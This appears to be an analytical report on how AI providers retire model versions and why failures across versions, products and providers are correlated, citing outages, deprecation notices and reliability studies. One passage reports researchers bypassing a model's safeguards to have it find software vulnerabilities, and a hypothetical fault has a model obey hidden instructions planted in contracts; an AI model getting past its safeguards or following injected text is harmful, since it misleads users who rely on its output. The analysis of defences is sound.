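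Anthropic released at least 15 models in 2026. If each lasts 14 months, the formula gives about 17.5 versions in service at once, close to the 18 that the company listed as active or deprecated in early December. If Anthropic kept every model for 40 months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, it would have about 50 in service. At the minimum of 80 accelerators per version from the earlier ChatGPT example, those 50 versions would need about 4,000 chips instead of 1,400, even if hardly anyone used the old models. A provider that releases models more often must therefore retire them sooner or set aside more hardware for them.

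Keeping old models available also adds maintenance work. A change to the serving stack can affect each model differently, as the faults of August 2025 did, so engineers have more versions to test. OpenAI has given related reasons for retiring models. It cited declining use in September 2025, and in April 2026 it said it wanted to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model.

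Providers may also retire an old model for safety reasons, since it may lack protections built into newer ones. OpenAI introduces its deprecation policy by saying it retires older models as it launches "safer and more capable" ones. This is a good reason to encourage customers to move, but it doesn't explain why a particular model must be retired after 12 months rather than 24, unless someone has found a specific danger in it.

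Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model forces customers who value it to migrate and takes it away from researchers who are studying it or using it for comparison. For example, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4, but OpenAI has since removed both from its standard API, so other researchers cannot repeat the test there. Anthropic also believes that retiring a model creates risks to safety and to model welfare, meaning any interests the model itself might have.

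### Ways to keep an old model longer

OpenAI says developers may in some cases be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity. This answers the capacity objection, because the customer pays for chips that would otherwise stand idle. But OpenAI does not offer this for every model or publish a price, and developers have to ask its sales team. A large bank might find the cost reasonable if changing models means months of new checks, while the contract tool's developer would probably find it cheaper to migrate.

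A developer can also move to a platform that retires the snapshot later. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own retirement dates for Claude, so either may keep a snapshot available for longer than Anthropic does. To switch, the developer has to change the code that sends requests and test the product on a different serving stack. Switching only postpones the migration to a newer model, so it makes most sense when a few more months would let the developer finish testing or skip a short-lived replacement.

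Waiting for an extension is less reliable. On 14 September 2026, 18 days before Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was due to be retired, Google Cloud postponed its retirement to 15 March 2027. The extension came too late to help customers who had already migrated, and without it, those who had not started would have had little time left to do so.

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. This could eventually help researchers, but it doesn't keep a retired model available to a company whose product still depends on it. A customer who must be certain of keeping a model needs to run an open-weight one on its own machines.

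## How forced retirements can break many systems on one day

Customers can move off a pinned snapshot at different times, but everyone still calling it on its retirement date loses access at the same time. A retirement can therefore cause the simultaneous failures that pinning is supposed to prevent, even if the replacement is a better model.

### From several versions to one

Customers adopt models at different times, so their products run on several snapshots. The provider sets one retirement date, sometimes for several snapshots. Products that still use a retired snapshot on that date fail together. Most other customers have switched to the provider's recommended replacement, so products that used to run on different versions now share one.

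Suppose 10,000 products use five snapshots, with 2,000 on each, and the provider retires all five on one day. If 95% of the products have moved in time, the other 500 fail that day. If 80% of the 9,500 that moved took the recommended replacement, a fault in that model can reach 7,600 products, compared with 2,000 for a fault in any one snapshot before the retirement. The provider could avoid most of the 500 failures by rerouting requests to the replacement, but that would put more products on it.

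| | Before the retirement | After, with errors | After, with rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products that stop working | 0 | 500 | Those whose requests the replacement rejects |
| Products on the most-used model | 2,000 | 7,600 | 8,100 |
| Products moved without their developers' tests | 0 | 0 | 500 |

OpenAI similarly plans to shut down two snapshots of GPT-4o and one each of GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all five, and also for customers leaving GPT-5 nano in December and GPT-5.4 nano in April. The image-reading bug that OpenAI fixed in September affected Luna, so a fault in the shared replacement is a realistic possibility.

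Fine-tuned models stop working when their base model does, which adds to the number of versions that disappear together. Customers who switch from one to Luna get a model without their custom training, and they may have less time than they expected to train another. A list published by TecAdmin (2026) in early December says OpenAI will stop accepting new training jobs on 15 December 2026, instead of 6 January 2027.

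### How well each step holds

The effect of a forced retirement depends on how evenly customers were spread across snapshots beforehand, and providers rarely publish that information. If nearly everyone already used one snapshot, retiring it would move them to another model without putting many more customers on the same one.

A model's retirement date also rarely applies to all its users, because companies that resell the model or build it into their own products often set earlier or later dates. GitHub (2026) planned to drop GPT-5 from Copilot, its programming assistant, ten months before OpenAI's retirement date. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, listed support for Claude 3.5 Sonnet until almost four months after Anthropic retired it.

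| Model | Platform | End date on the platform | Provider's own date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DigitalOcean | 19 February 2026 | 28 October 2025 |
| Claude 3 Opus | DigitalOcean | 25 February 2026 | 5 January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | GitHub Copilot | 17 February 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | GitHub Copilot | 17 February 2026 | 5 August 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Snowflake | 1 May 2026 | 15 June 2026 |
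| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GitHub Copilot | 1 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 |

When platforms retire a model on different dates, fewer products break on any one day, but products on the same platform still share a date. GitHub, for example, scheduled at least six models for removal from Copilot on 1 September.

Platforms also pass retirements on to customers who may never have dealt with the model's provider. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* warned users of its data platform that queries naming Claude Opus 4 would fail after 1 May. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* similarly warned people who use its service to automate office tasks. These notices show how one retirement can reach many firms, but they were written in advance and don't show how many customers were unprepared.

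Some customers will almost certainly miss a deadline because model names are easy to forget. TecAdmin advises developers to search scheduled scripts, server settings and plugin settings pages, where someone may have chosen GPT-5 months ago. The 5% in the example is an assumption, and the real share could be much lower.

Some products that miss the deadline fail visibly only later. A chatbot shows errors at once, but a monthly report might not fail for weeks, and a missing backup model can go unnoticed for even longer. *Production pipeline broken after Gemini 3 Flash Preview stopped working* (Rinkesh, 2026) describes a system that extracted questions and answers from scanned documents. When its main model began to fail in June 2026, the system tried two Gemini 2.0 models that Google had shut down on 1 June. Rinkesh's logs show that both returned "not found" errors on 18 June. The next backup,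 Gemini 2.5 Flash, cut its answers short.

Customers who moved do not all end up on the same model, because recommendations change. OpenAI changed its advice to GPT-5 customers at least three times between June 2026, when it recommended GPT-5.5, and December, when TecAdmin listed GPT-6.2 Sol. Customers who moved early are therefore spread over several models, and those who waited are the most likely to end up on the same one. Early movers who followed OpenAI's June advice to replace GPT-5 nano with GPT-5.4 nano will also have to move again by 1 April 2027.

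Intermediaries can also send customers to different replacements. One intermediary, Make, suggested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to customers leaving Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, while Anthropic now lists Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 4.8. The 80% in the example is therefore more plausible for customers who move in the last few weeks than for all customers.

### Why changing the model name may not be enough

A developer who discovers the deadline on the last day can often fix the product by editing one line, but sometimes the new model doesn't accept the rest of the request.

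On 21 October 2026 Anthropic released a new version of its API that no longer accepts the sampling parameters temperature, top_p and top_k, which control how randomly the model chooses tokens. Requests that include any of them get a 400 ("bad request") error for any model. Older versions of the API return this error only for Claude 4.7 and later models and Mythos Preview, and only if the developer sets the parameter to a non-default value.

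The same day, Anthropic released new versions of its client libraries, which many developers use to send requests. The updated libraries call the new API version by default. A product that sets a temperature can therefore break when its developer changes the model, or when they upgrade the library but keep the same model.

Suppose the contract tool runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It sets the temperature to zero to make its summaries more consistent, and it forces the model to call a function that stores the clause numbers in a table. Anthropic has retired Sonnet 4.5 and recommends Sonnet 5.5, which rejects the temperature setting and forced function calls. If the developer changes only the model name, the tool will still fail, but with a different error.

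Shared software can spread the same problem to many products. In *Claude newer models throw error when using `temperature` and `top_p`*, an issue on the tracker for the website-building system Drupal, lbesenyei reported that Drupal's AI software could trigger errors on newer Claude models because of the sampling parameters it sent. Websites that rely on such software may have to wait for its maintainers to fix it.

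OpenAI's replacements differ in similar ways. GPT-5 accepted "minimal" as a level of reasoning effort, but TecAdmin found that GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna do not list it. Their lowest level is "none", which GPT-6.2 Sol rejects.

Prices can change as well. GPT-5 mini cost $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens. Terra, its recommended replacement, costs $1 and $5. For a product that reads a billion tokens a month and writes 50 million, the monthly bill would rise from $350 to $1,250. With Luna, it would be $125. If Luna's answers are good enough, customers with large volumes have a reason to ignore the recommendation, which would bring still more of them to Luna.

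In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer using GPT-5 mini for high-volume classification asked whether the undated name would keep working after the dated snapshot shut down. It will not, because both names point to the same snapshot and OpenAI is retiring both.

A newer model can cost more to use even if the price per token stays the same. In *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer pointed out that the newer Claude model could split the same text into up to 1.35 times as many tokens.

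### Errors and silent replacements

An error is easier to notice than a switch to another model, such as Google's rerouting of Gemini requests. Companies between the provider and the user can also make such a switch. Retell, which runs AI phone agents, moved customers from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.0 Flash on 2 May 2026 to avoid an interruption on 17 June, when Google planned to shut down the old model. In *Why gemini 2.5 flash is removed?*, Retell told a customer that prompts written for 2.5 Flash might need adjusting. Google kept postponing the shutdown, so Retell's customers changed models seven months before they had to.

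A gateway can hide a rejected setting in the same way. OpenRouter ignores the sampling parameters that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports, while Anthropic's API returns an error if a developer has changed them. Products that use OpenRouter keep working, but a developer who set the temperature to zero may not know that the setting has no effect.

Silent replacement can do more total harm than errors because its effects can last longer. If 500 products get errors and their developers fix them in four hours, the loss is 2,000 product-hours. If the provider reroutes all 500 and only 50 give worse answers, but nobody notices for three weeks, about 25,000 product-hours are affected. The two totals are not directly comparable, because an hour of slightly worse answers usually matters less than an hour with none.

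### The withdrawal of Codex in March 2023

OpenAI's Codex was a version of GPT-3 trained further on code. On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would stop supporting the model that Thursday. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, noted that Codex had been a free beta for over a year and that people used it for much more than programming. He thought such short notice would shake developers' confidence in OpenAI.

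The effect on research was easier to see than the effect on products. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* estimated that about 100 academic papers had used Codex, after finding 96 preprints that mentioned it in their abstracts. This search would have included papers that only discussed Codex and missed papers that used it without naming it in the abstract. Researchers who repeated an experiment on another model and got a different result could not tell whether the original paper was wrong or the models differed.

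OpenAI recommended that everyone using Codex switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* suggested that the newer model was probably better at coding, while AI Snake Oil said it was worse in some settings. Anyone trying to reproduce a Codex result still needed Codex, even if the newer model was better.

After researchers objected, OpenAI let them apply to keep using Codex for a limited time. Developers also complained. The dates and the partial reversal are well established, but nobody appears to have counted how many products stopped working when OpenAI shut Codex down that Thursday.

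### Gemini shutdowns in 2026

The evidence of disruption around the June shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash comes mainly from developers' posts on Google's forum. Nobody has independently checked these posts, and they cannot show how common the problems were.

Some problems began before the retirement date. One customer asked in *Gemini 2.0 flash discontinuation date* whether the models would shut down on 31 March, as Google had said earlier, or on 1 June. In *Persistent 429 errors on Gemini 2.0 Flash (~1 month)*, another reported almost a month of errors that normally mean a customer has sent too many requests, despite very low use. A long notice period is less useful if the old model is unreliable during it.

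Other developers said the replacements were not good enough. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a developer who had relied on a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote that Gemini 3 Flash gave false answers 90% of the time on the same simple task, and that Gemini 3.1 was too slow and expensive. This is one person's account of one product, but it shows why a customer who knew about a deadline might still not have switched models.

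The clearest example of a simultaneous failure is the accidental shutdown of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Requests for the model suddenly began to fail with a message that it was no longer available, while Google still listed 16 October as its earliest shutdown date. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, one developer reported "a massive production outage" and another said their application was completely offline. In *Gemini 2.5 flash suddenly return 404*, someone evidently on Google's staff blamed a configuration problem and said the rollback would take about 45 minutes to reach every region.

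Google had not retired the model, and these customers had been told they had months left, so many more of them were probably using it than would be on a real retirement date. The incident still confirms that products from unrelated firms fail together when one model name stops working, though the posts do not show how many were affected.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and withdrew it that Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. It barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards.

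Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disputed the danger, saying less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.

GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot the same day. GitLab's incident record, *2026-06-13* (2026), describes errors for everyone who selected Fable 5 in its chat tool. Users could manually choose another model, and GitLab stopped the errors by removing Fable 5 from its services. Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* says the content-management software company moved every affected agent to Claude Opus 4.8 with no downtime, and that the agents stayed there afterwards unless customers switched them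 back.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms the next day, with cloud platforms to follow. The restored model had a new safety filter that flagged harmless programming requests more often and sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes anecdotal complaints from some users that the model had got worse. A product that kept using the same model name could therefore fail in June and behave differently in July.

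Fable 5 was only three days old when Anthropic suspended access to it, so few products can have depended on it. GitLab rated its own incident at severity 3. Customers who had pinned an older Claude model were unaffected, but those whose software automatically adopted the newest model were more exposed. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised firms to check their aliases, routing rules and fallbacks for any that still pointed to Fable 5.

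Opus 4.8 was a common replacement that week. It took over from Fable 5 at Cosmic, and Anthropic lists it as the replacement for Opus 4, which retired on 15 June. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) reports that the next day, about 10% of requests to all Sonnet and Opus models failed for 37 minutes, and Opus 4.8 continued to fail at that rate for another 80 minutes. The report does not connect the errors with the extra customers, and the first phase affected other models too. But anyone who had just moved to Opus 4.8 was exposed to the same fault as its other users.

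### No documented mass outage so far

Nobody appears to have documented a large simultaneous outage caused by a planned model retirement. In the best-documented sudden losses, customers had three days' notice for Codex and none for Fable 5, and the Gemini 2.5 Flash failure was an accident. This record suggests that ordinary notice periods work for most customers, but it is weak evidence that few products fail. A small firm has little reason to report that a forgotten script stopped working, and providers do not usually disclose how many requests they still receive for a retired model.

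OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5, o3 and four related models on 11 December 2026, which will be a larger test. TecAdmin confirmed at the start of the month that the date still stood and that OpenAI would return errors instead of rerouting requests.

### Ways to spread out the failures

A provider could give customers different retirement dates. If it divided the 10,000 products at random into ten groups and retired the old model for one group each week, about 50 products would fail each week instead of 500 on one day. The first failures might also reveal a popular plugin that still used the old name, in time to warn the other groups. The provider would have to run the old model for nine more weeks or start retiring it nine weeks earlier, and the first group might reasonably complain about losing it before the others.

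Google staggered the end of Gemini 2.0 Flash, closing it to new customers on 6 March 2026 and to everyone else on 1 June. This stopped new products from adopting the model, but existing products would still all lose access on the same day. The early cutoff also caused problems at Vapi, a platform for voice agents. *Knowledge Base — Gemini model availability issue* describes a customer with a new Google account who got errors because Vapi's menu offered only Gemini 2.0 and older models. GitHub made a more useful exception when it let individual subscribers on annual plans keep Claude Sonnet 4.6 after removing it for other Copilot customers.

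Short trial shutdowns could reveal forgotten products while the old model is still available. The provider would announce a time, refuse all requests for the old model for an hour, and then restore it. When Google accidentally shut down Gemini 2.5 Flash, the developers who lost service learned which of their products depended on the model. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's deprecation policy includes such trials.

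A one-hour trial shutdown at a random time has only about a 4% chance of interrupting a short job that runs once a day. Six four-hour trials covering every hour of the day would interrupt it, but they would take busy products offline for 24 hours in total. The provider could reduce this harm by exempting customers who confirm that they know about the retirement.

Refusing a random 1% of requests would be less disruptive but easier to miss. A product that sends 100 requests a day would get about seven errors a week. If it automatically retried each failed request once, it would show an error only about once every 14 weeks.

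Rerouting is safer if customers choose it, as they can on Azure. If 300 of the 500 late products had chosen rerouting, only 200 would fail with an error. The provider should also tell customers which model answered, as Anthropic does when it sends a blocked Fable 5 request to Opus 4.8.

A longer overlap helps customers who are migrating. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 products have nobody maintaining them, and half of the maintained products still on the old model move each month. About 1,500 products would still use the old model after three months, and about 450 after six. Another six months would only reduce the number to about 300, almost all of them unmaintained. This supports the request in *Gemini model lifecycle is incompatible with production workloads, reconsidering provider choice*, where a customer asked Google to promise 60 or 90 days, more than it supports keeping every model for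 years.

Machine-readable shutdown dates, such as those in OpenAI's API, let software help remind developers. For example, a developer's automated tests could start to fail 90 days before a shutdown. Precise times would help too. The customer who asked about GPT-5 mini said OpenAI's notice gave 10 December, while its website gives 11 December. But a provider's date is of little use to customers of a platform with its own schedule, and no date helps if nobody maintains the product.

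Moving to a cloud platform that keeps the old model longer can help with an ordinary retirement but may not help in an emergency. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, it asked Amazon Web Services to revoke access in every region, according to a Reuters report cited in The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*.

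## Whether spreading updates over time makes failures independent

Pins, ramps and staggered retirements keep products from all changing on the same day, but timing alone cannot make their failures independent. If an update that makes a model omit clause numbers reaches ten groups of customers in ten successive weeks, every group fails for the same reason. Spreading the update out helps because the provider can see the first group fail and stop the rollout before it reaches the other nine.

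A canary release is useful because failures within one version are closely related, so a fault in the first 1% of traffic is likely to affect the rest. Keeping some customers on an older version, by contrast, protects them only if failures in different versions are mostly unrelated.

### Four premises

The case for spreading out updates rests on four premises:

1. The fault is new in the update.
2. It shows while few people are exposed.
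3. Users of other versions do not share it.
4. There is a working version to return to.

Many serious faults predate the update being rolled out. A model may have learned a bias from its training data several versions ago, or may always have followed instructions hidden in documents. A defender of staged updates can accept this, because the practices only need to address faults that updates introduce, which Xu and Wu's results show are common.

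The second premise fails for faults that are rare, slow to appear or pleasing to users, as the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update was. Longer soak periods and better measures can reveal some of these faults during the ramp, but not those whose trigger has not yet occurred.

The third premise is the most doubtful, since a provider's versions share training data, methods and a serving stack. For example, the compiler bug of August 2025 affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly two other models. But customers on an old version still benefit if it shares only some of the new version's faults, because they avoid the rest.

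A rollback may be impossible because the provider has retired the old version or lacks the chips to serve it again. The old version may also be faulty, like the one OpenAI restored in April 2025, which still flattered users too much. But the old version only has to be better than the new one, and the provider can keep it ready until the new one has a track record. Even so, a rollback cannot recover files that an agent has deleted.

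### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have a simple way to calculate how much a shared cause matters. The beta-factor model, as ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains, splits each unit's failures into two parts. A share *b* comes from causes that hit all units together, and the rest comes from separate faults. For two units that each fail with probability *p*,

probability that both fail ≈ *bp* + [(1 − *b*)*p*]²

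Suppose the contract tool's developer keeps the previous model version as a backup, and each version fails on 1% of requests. If the failures are independent, both versions fail on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of requests, or one in 10,000. If *b*, the fraction of each version's failures that come from a shared cause, is 0.1, both fail from a shared cause on 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of requests and from separate causes on 0.009² = 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, roughly eleven times the rate for independent failures.

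| Shared part of failures, *b* | Both versions fail, per 10,000 requests | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 times |
| 0.01 | 2 | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 11 | 11 times |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 times |
| 1 | 100 | 100 times |

Adding a third version while keeping *b* at 0.1 would reduce joint failures only from about 11 to about 10 requests in 10,000. Halving *b* with two versions would reduce them to about 6. As each version becomes more reliable, joint failures become more frequent relative to what we would expect if the versions failed independently. If each version failed on only one request in 1,000 and *b* were 0.1, joint failures would be about 100 times as frequent as under independence.

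The model is crude because it assumes, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* notes, that every unit fails whenever the common cause occurs. A fault in a shared serving stack may spoil a request on one version but not the same request on another. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) adapts the model to three language-model agents that vote on an answer. It treats the shared fraction as unknown and varies it, because even agents built on different models often share a prompt template, a source of evidence and some training data.

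Estimating *b* is difficult when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 1%, a developer who gives both versions the same 10,000 test cases can expect 11 joint failures if *b* is 0.1 and one if it is zero. If each version fails only once in 10,000 requests, a *b* of 0.1 produces one joint failure in 100,000 requests, and ruling out a *b* that high would take about 300,000 test cases without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli likewise argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates required of software on which lives depend.

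### Programs written by people who never spoke

The classic test of independence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, which examined a method that runs several programs written to the same specification and takes a majority vote. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could consult any reference book but were not to discuss the project with one another.

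Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

*Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post, calculates that two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times if their failures had been independent. They did so 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so teaching at a single university does not explain the result. In one case, programmers checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring an angle, but forgot that two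 different angles indicate a line.

About half the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing tends to remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If the second explanation is right, a good regression suite could lower each version's failure rate while raising *b*, because the versions would share the failures that remain.

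Knight and Leveson's experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and they did not conclude that voting never works. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated it with AI coding agents that wrote programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Many calculated the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

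Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that had failed 10,469 times. The worst groups failed 419 times because their members shared a mistake.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for mistakes that language models share. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

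On the smaller leaderboard, the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the larger one, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. After allowing for accuracy and other features, two models from the same company agreed more often, by 2.2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 6.6 on the larger. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

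Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so unrelated models could choose the same ones. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, based on the wrong answers that other models gave to the same question. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) instead adjust for accuracy and use the probability that each model assigns to every option. They also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

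Results for programming suggest the opposite answer to that last question. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 problems and checked whether their programs failed the same tests. Stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. But they excluded very easy and very hard problems, and they counted shared test failures, while Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers. It would be unsafe to assume from either result that *b* will rise or fall as models improve.

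Both studies found that failures were far from independent even across different models. When Nogueira and colleagues combined five programs from different models by majority vote, they obtained only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% for five programs from one model. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no way of choosing among their answers could have solved those.

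In other work, the models' mistakes overlap much less. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined four models' translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. Of the 150 passages that at least one model translated with a major error, 132 had major errors in only one model's translation. This count probably understates the overlap, because the researchers judged only translations that a first check had marked as unusual, which left more than half of the translations of those passages unjudged.

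### Successive versions from one provider

A customer who pins an old snapshot usually relies on differences between two versions of the same provider's model. The Llama update that Echterhoff and colleagues studied gives a rough idea of how often such versions fail on the same questions. Llama 2 was wrong on 27.1% of the questions, including 10.3% that Llama 1 had answered correctly. Both were therefore wrong on 16.8%, more than twice the 7.4% expected if their errors were independent. Llama 1 was also wrong on 62% of the questions that Llama 2 got wrong.

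*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tracked one possible flaw through several updates. Models from five providers read a startup pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name, gender and university varied. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, a year later and again five weeks after that, using a total of 248,400 requests. In all 16 runs, the model gave more money to founders from elite universities.

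The preference for elite founders persisted when a successor replaced a retired model, but its form could change. DeepSeek's old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders and, when it invested, gave them about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts might have thought the newer model was fairer.

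Of the four providers with both an old and a new model, Facchini tested only OpenAI's pair on the same day. The tests for the other three pairs were a year apart, so something other than the new version could have contributed to the change. The study shows that a shared flaw can persist across versions and companies, but it cannot show how common such flaws are, because Facchini chose this preference partly to meet the requirement that it be present in all the models.

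Other flaws shrink without disappearing. *ProbeLLM* (2026) sorted the failures of OpenAI's models into types and found 16 in GPT-3.5 but only five in GPT-5.2, including some of the original 16. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) measured how often models reached correct answers to science questions through shortcuts. The rate fell with each new GPT and Gemini Pro version tested, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 both took shortcuts, and 4.8 took more of them and scored lower.

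### From benchmark questions to products

Kim and colleagues measured the 60% agreement only on questions that both models got wrong, so it is not an estimate of *b* and does not show how often both models fail. Two models that each fail independently on 1% of questions would both fail on one in 10,000, even if they always chose the same wrong answer on those questions.

Benchmark results can show that models share misconceptions. If a contract tool asks two such models about the same difficult clause, both may give the same wrong answer, so the tool should not treat agreement as confirmation. But a shared misconception about military history may never cause trouble in a product that summarises leases, and many product failures have other causes, such as a rejected setting, a missing clause number or a routing error. Two models that never make the same mistake on a benchmark can still fail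 together if they run on the same faulty servers.

Kim and colleagues tested a setting closer to a product by simulating a job market. They had 20 models rate applicants for the same job and let each firm interview its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and good independent judges would also have rejected them. The simulation shows how similar judgments accumulate across firms, but it doesn't measure how many of the rejections were mistakes.

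### Three faults compared

Three hypothetical faults in the contract tool's model show which practices depend on which premises. In the first, an update drops clause numbers from every summary as soon as it goes live. In the second, every version the provider has ever offered follows hidden instructions to call a harsh clause harmless. In the third, an update released in October works correctly until the date in the prompt reaches 1 January 2027, then treats every contract signed in 2026 as expired.

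| Practice | New fault, visible at once | Old flaw in every version | Fault silent until 1 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression suite | Catches it if a case checks clause numbers | Shows no change between versions | Catches it only if the developer sets the date forward |
| Canary and ramp | Reveal it and limit its spread | Show no difference, and delay a repair | Finish before it appears |
| Pinning the old version | Protects the customer until migration | Preserves the flaw | Protects customers who have not yet moved |
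| Rollback | Restores good summaries | Restores the same flaw | Works if the old version is still available |

All four premises hold for the missing clause numbers, provided somebody checks for them. This is the kind of fault that staged updates handle best.

To guard against the hidden text, the provider has to look for the flaw directly, for example by paying red-teamers to attack the model, and the developer can strip hidden text from contracts before the model sees them. Moving to another provider might not help. Kim and colleagues found that coming from the same company added only a few points to models' agreement on wrong answers, so most of the agreement remained between models from different companies. A second provider is a much better defence against faults in the serving stack.

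Even a long, careful ramp would not catch the silent fault. The provider could observe millions of conversations in November without any failures, but the rule of three would not bound the failure rate in January, because the November conversations did not include the condition that triggers the fault. Developers can run their test suites with the date set to the new year, the end of a quarter or 29 February, but they have to think of the trigger first. It could also be a new law, a new file format or the first contract over a certain length.

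Having customers on different versions limits how many products fail together. If 600 of 1,000 products have moved to a faulty new version by 1 January, those 600 fail together, but the other 400 keep working and the provider can return the 600 to the old version. If the provider retired the old version in December, all 1,000 may fail, with no old version to return to. This is more likely when customers who switch late all move to the same recommended replacement.

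Ordinary software can contain faults that early checks miss. One fault that Knight and Leveson describe went undetected in 200 acceptance tests and then caused 607 failures in a million runs. CrowdStrike's outage is a closer example, because staged releases of its software could not reveal a fault that no file triggered until months later.

### The price of keeping many versions

When a provider keeps more versions live, it has less traffic to judge each one by. Detecting a rise in bad answers from 2% to 2.5% requires 14,000 conversations. A version that handles a million conversations a day reaches that number in about 20 minutes, while one that handles 1,000 takes two weeks. Customers also have more to check. Facchini's results suggest that a fairness audit of one version does not reliably describe its successor, so a firm that uses three versions for hiring would need to audit all three.

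Running different versions also keeps known flaws in use. Suppose the provider learns that the hidden-text flaw causes two bad summaries a day across all products, and releases a version without it. The new version has a 5% chance of containing another fault that would cause 200 bad summaries a day if everyone used it. The provider would notice that fault after one day and roll back immediately.

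If customers move at an even pace over 90 days, the old version handles the equivalent of 45 days of full traffic, and its flaw causes 90 bad summaries. About 0.6% of traffic is on the new version during its first day, so the risk of a new fault adds less than 0.1 to the expected total. If everyone moves at once, the old flaw causes no more bad summaries, but the new version adds an expected 0.05 × 200 = 10. The table gives the totals for three levels of harm from the old flaw.

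| Bad summaries a day from the old flaw | Everyone moves at once | Move over one week | Move over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 10 | 7.7 | 90 |
| 20 | 10 | 71 | 900 |

The calculation leaves out the extra days on the old version after a rollback, and it treats all bad summaries as equally serious. Still, spreading the change over a week is better than an immediate switch unless the known flaw is severe, and better than a 90-day migration in every row. The 90-day migration would look better if the new fault could go undetected for weeks or if customers needed that long to test. Providers can also repair a known flaw in the old version, or filter out the attack, to give customers more time to change models.

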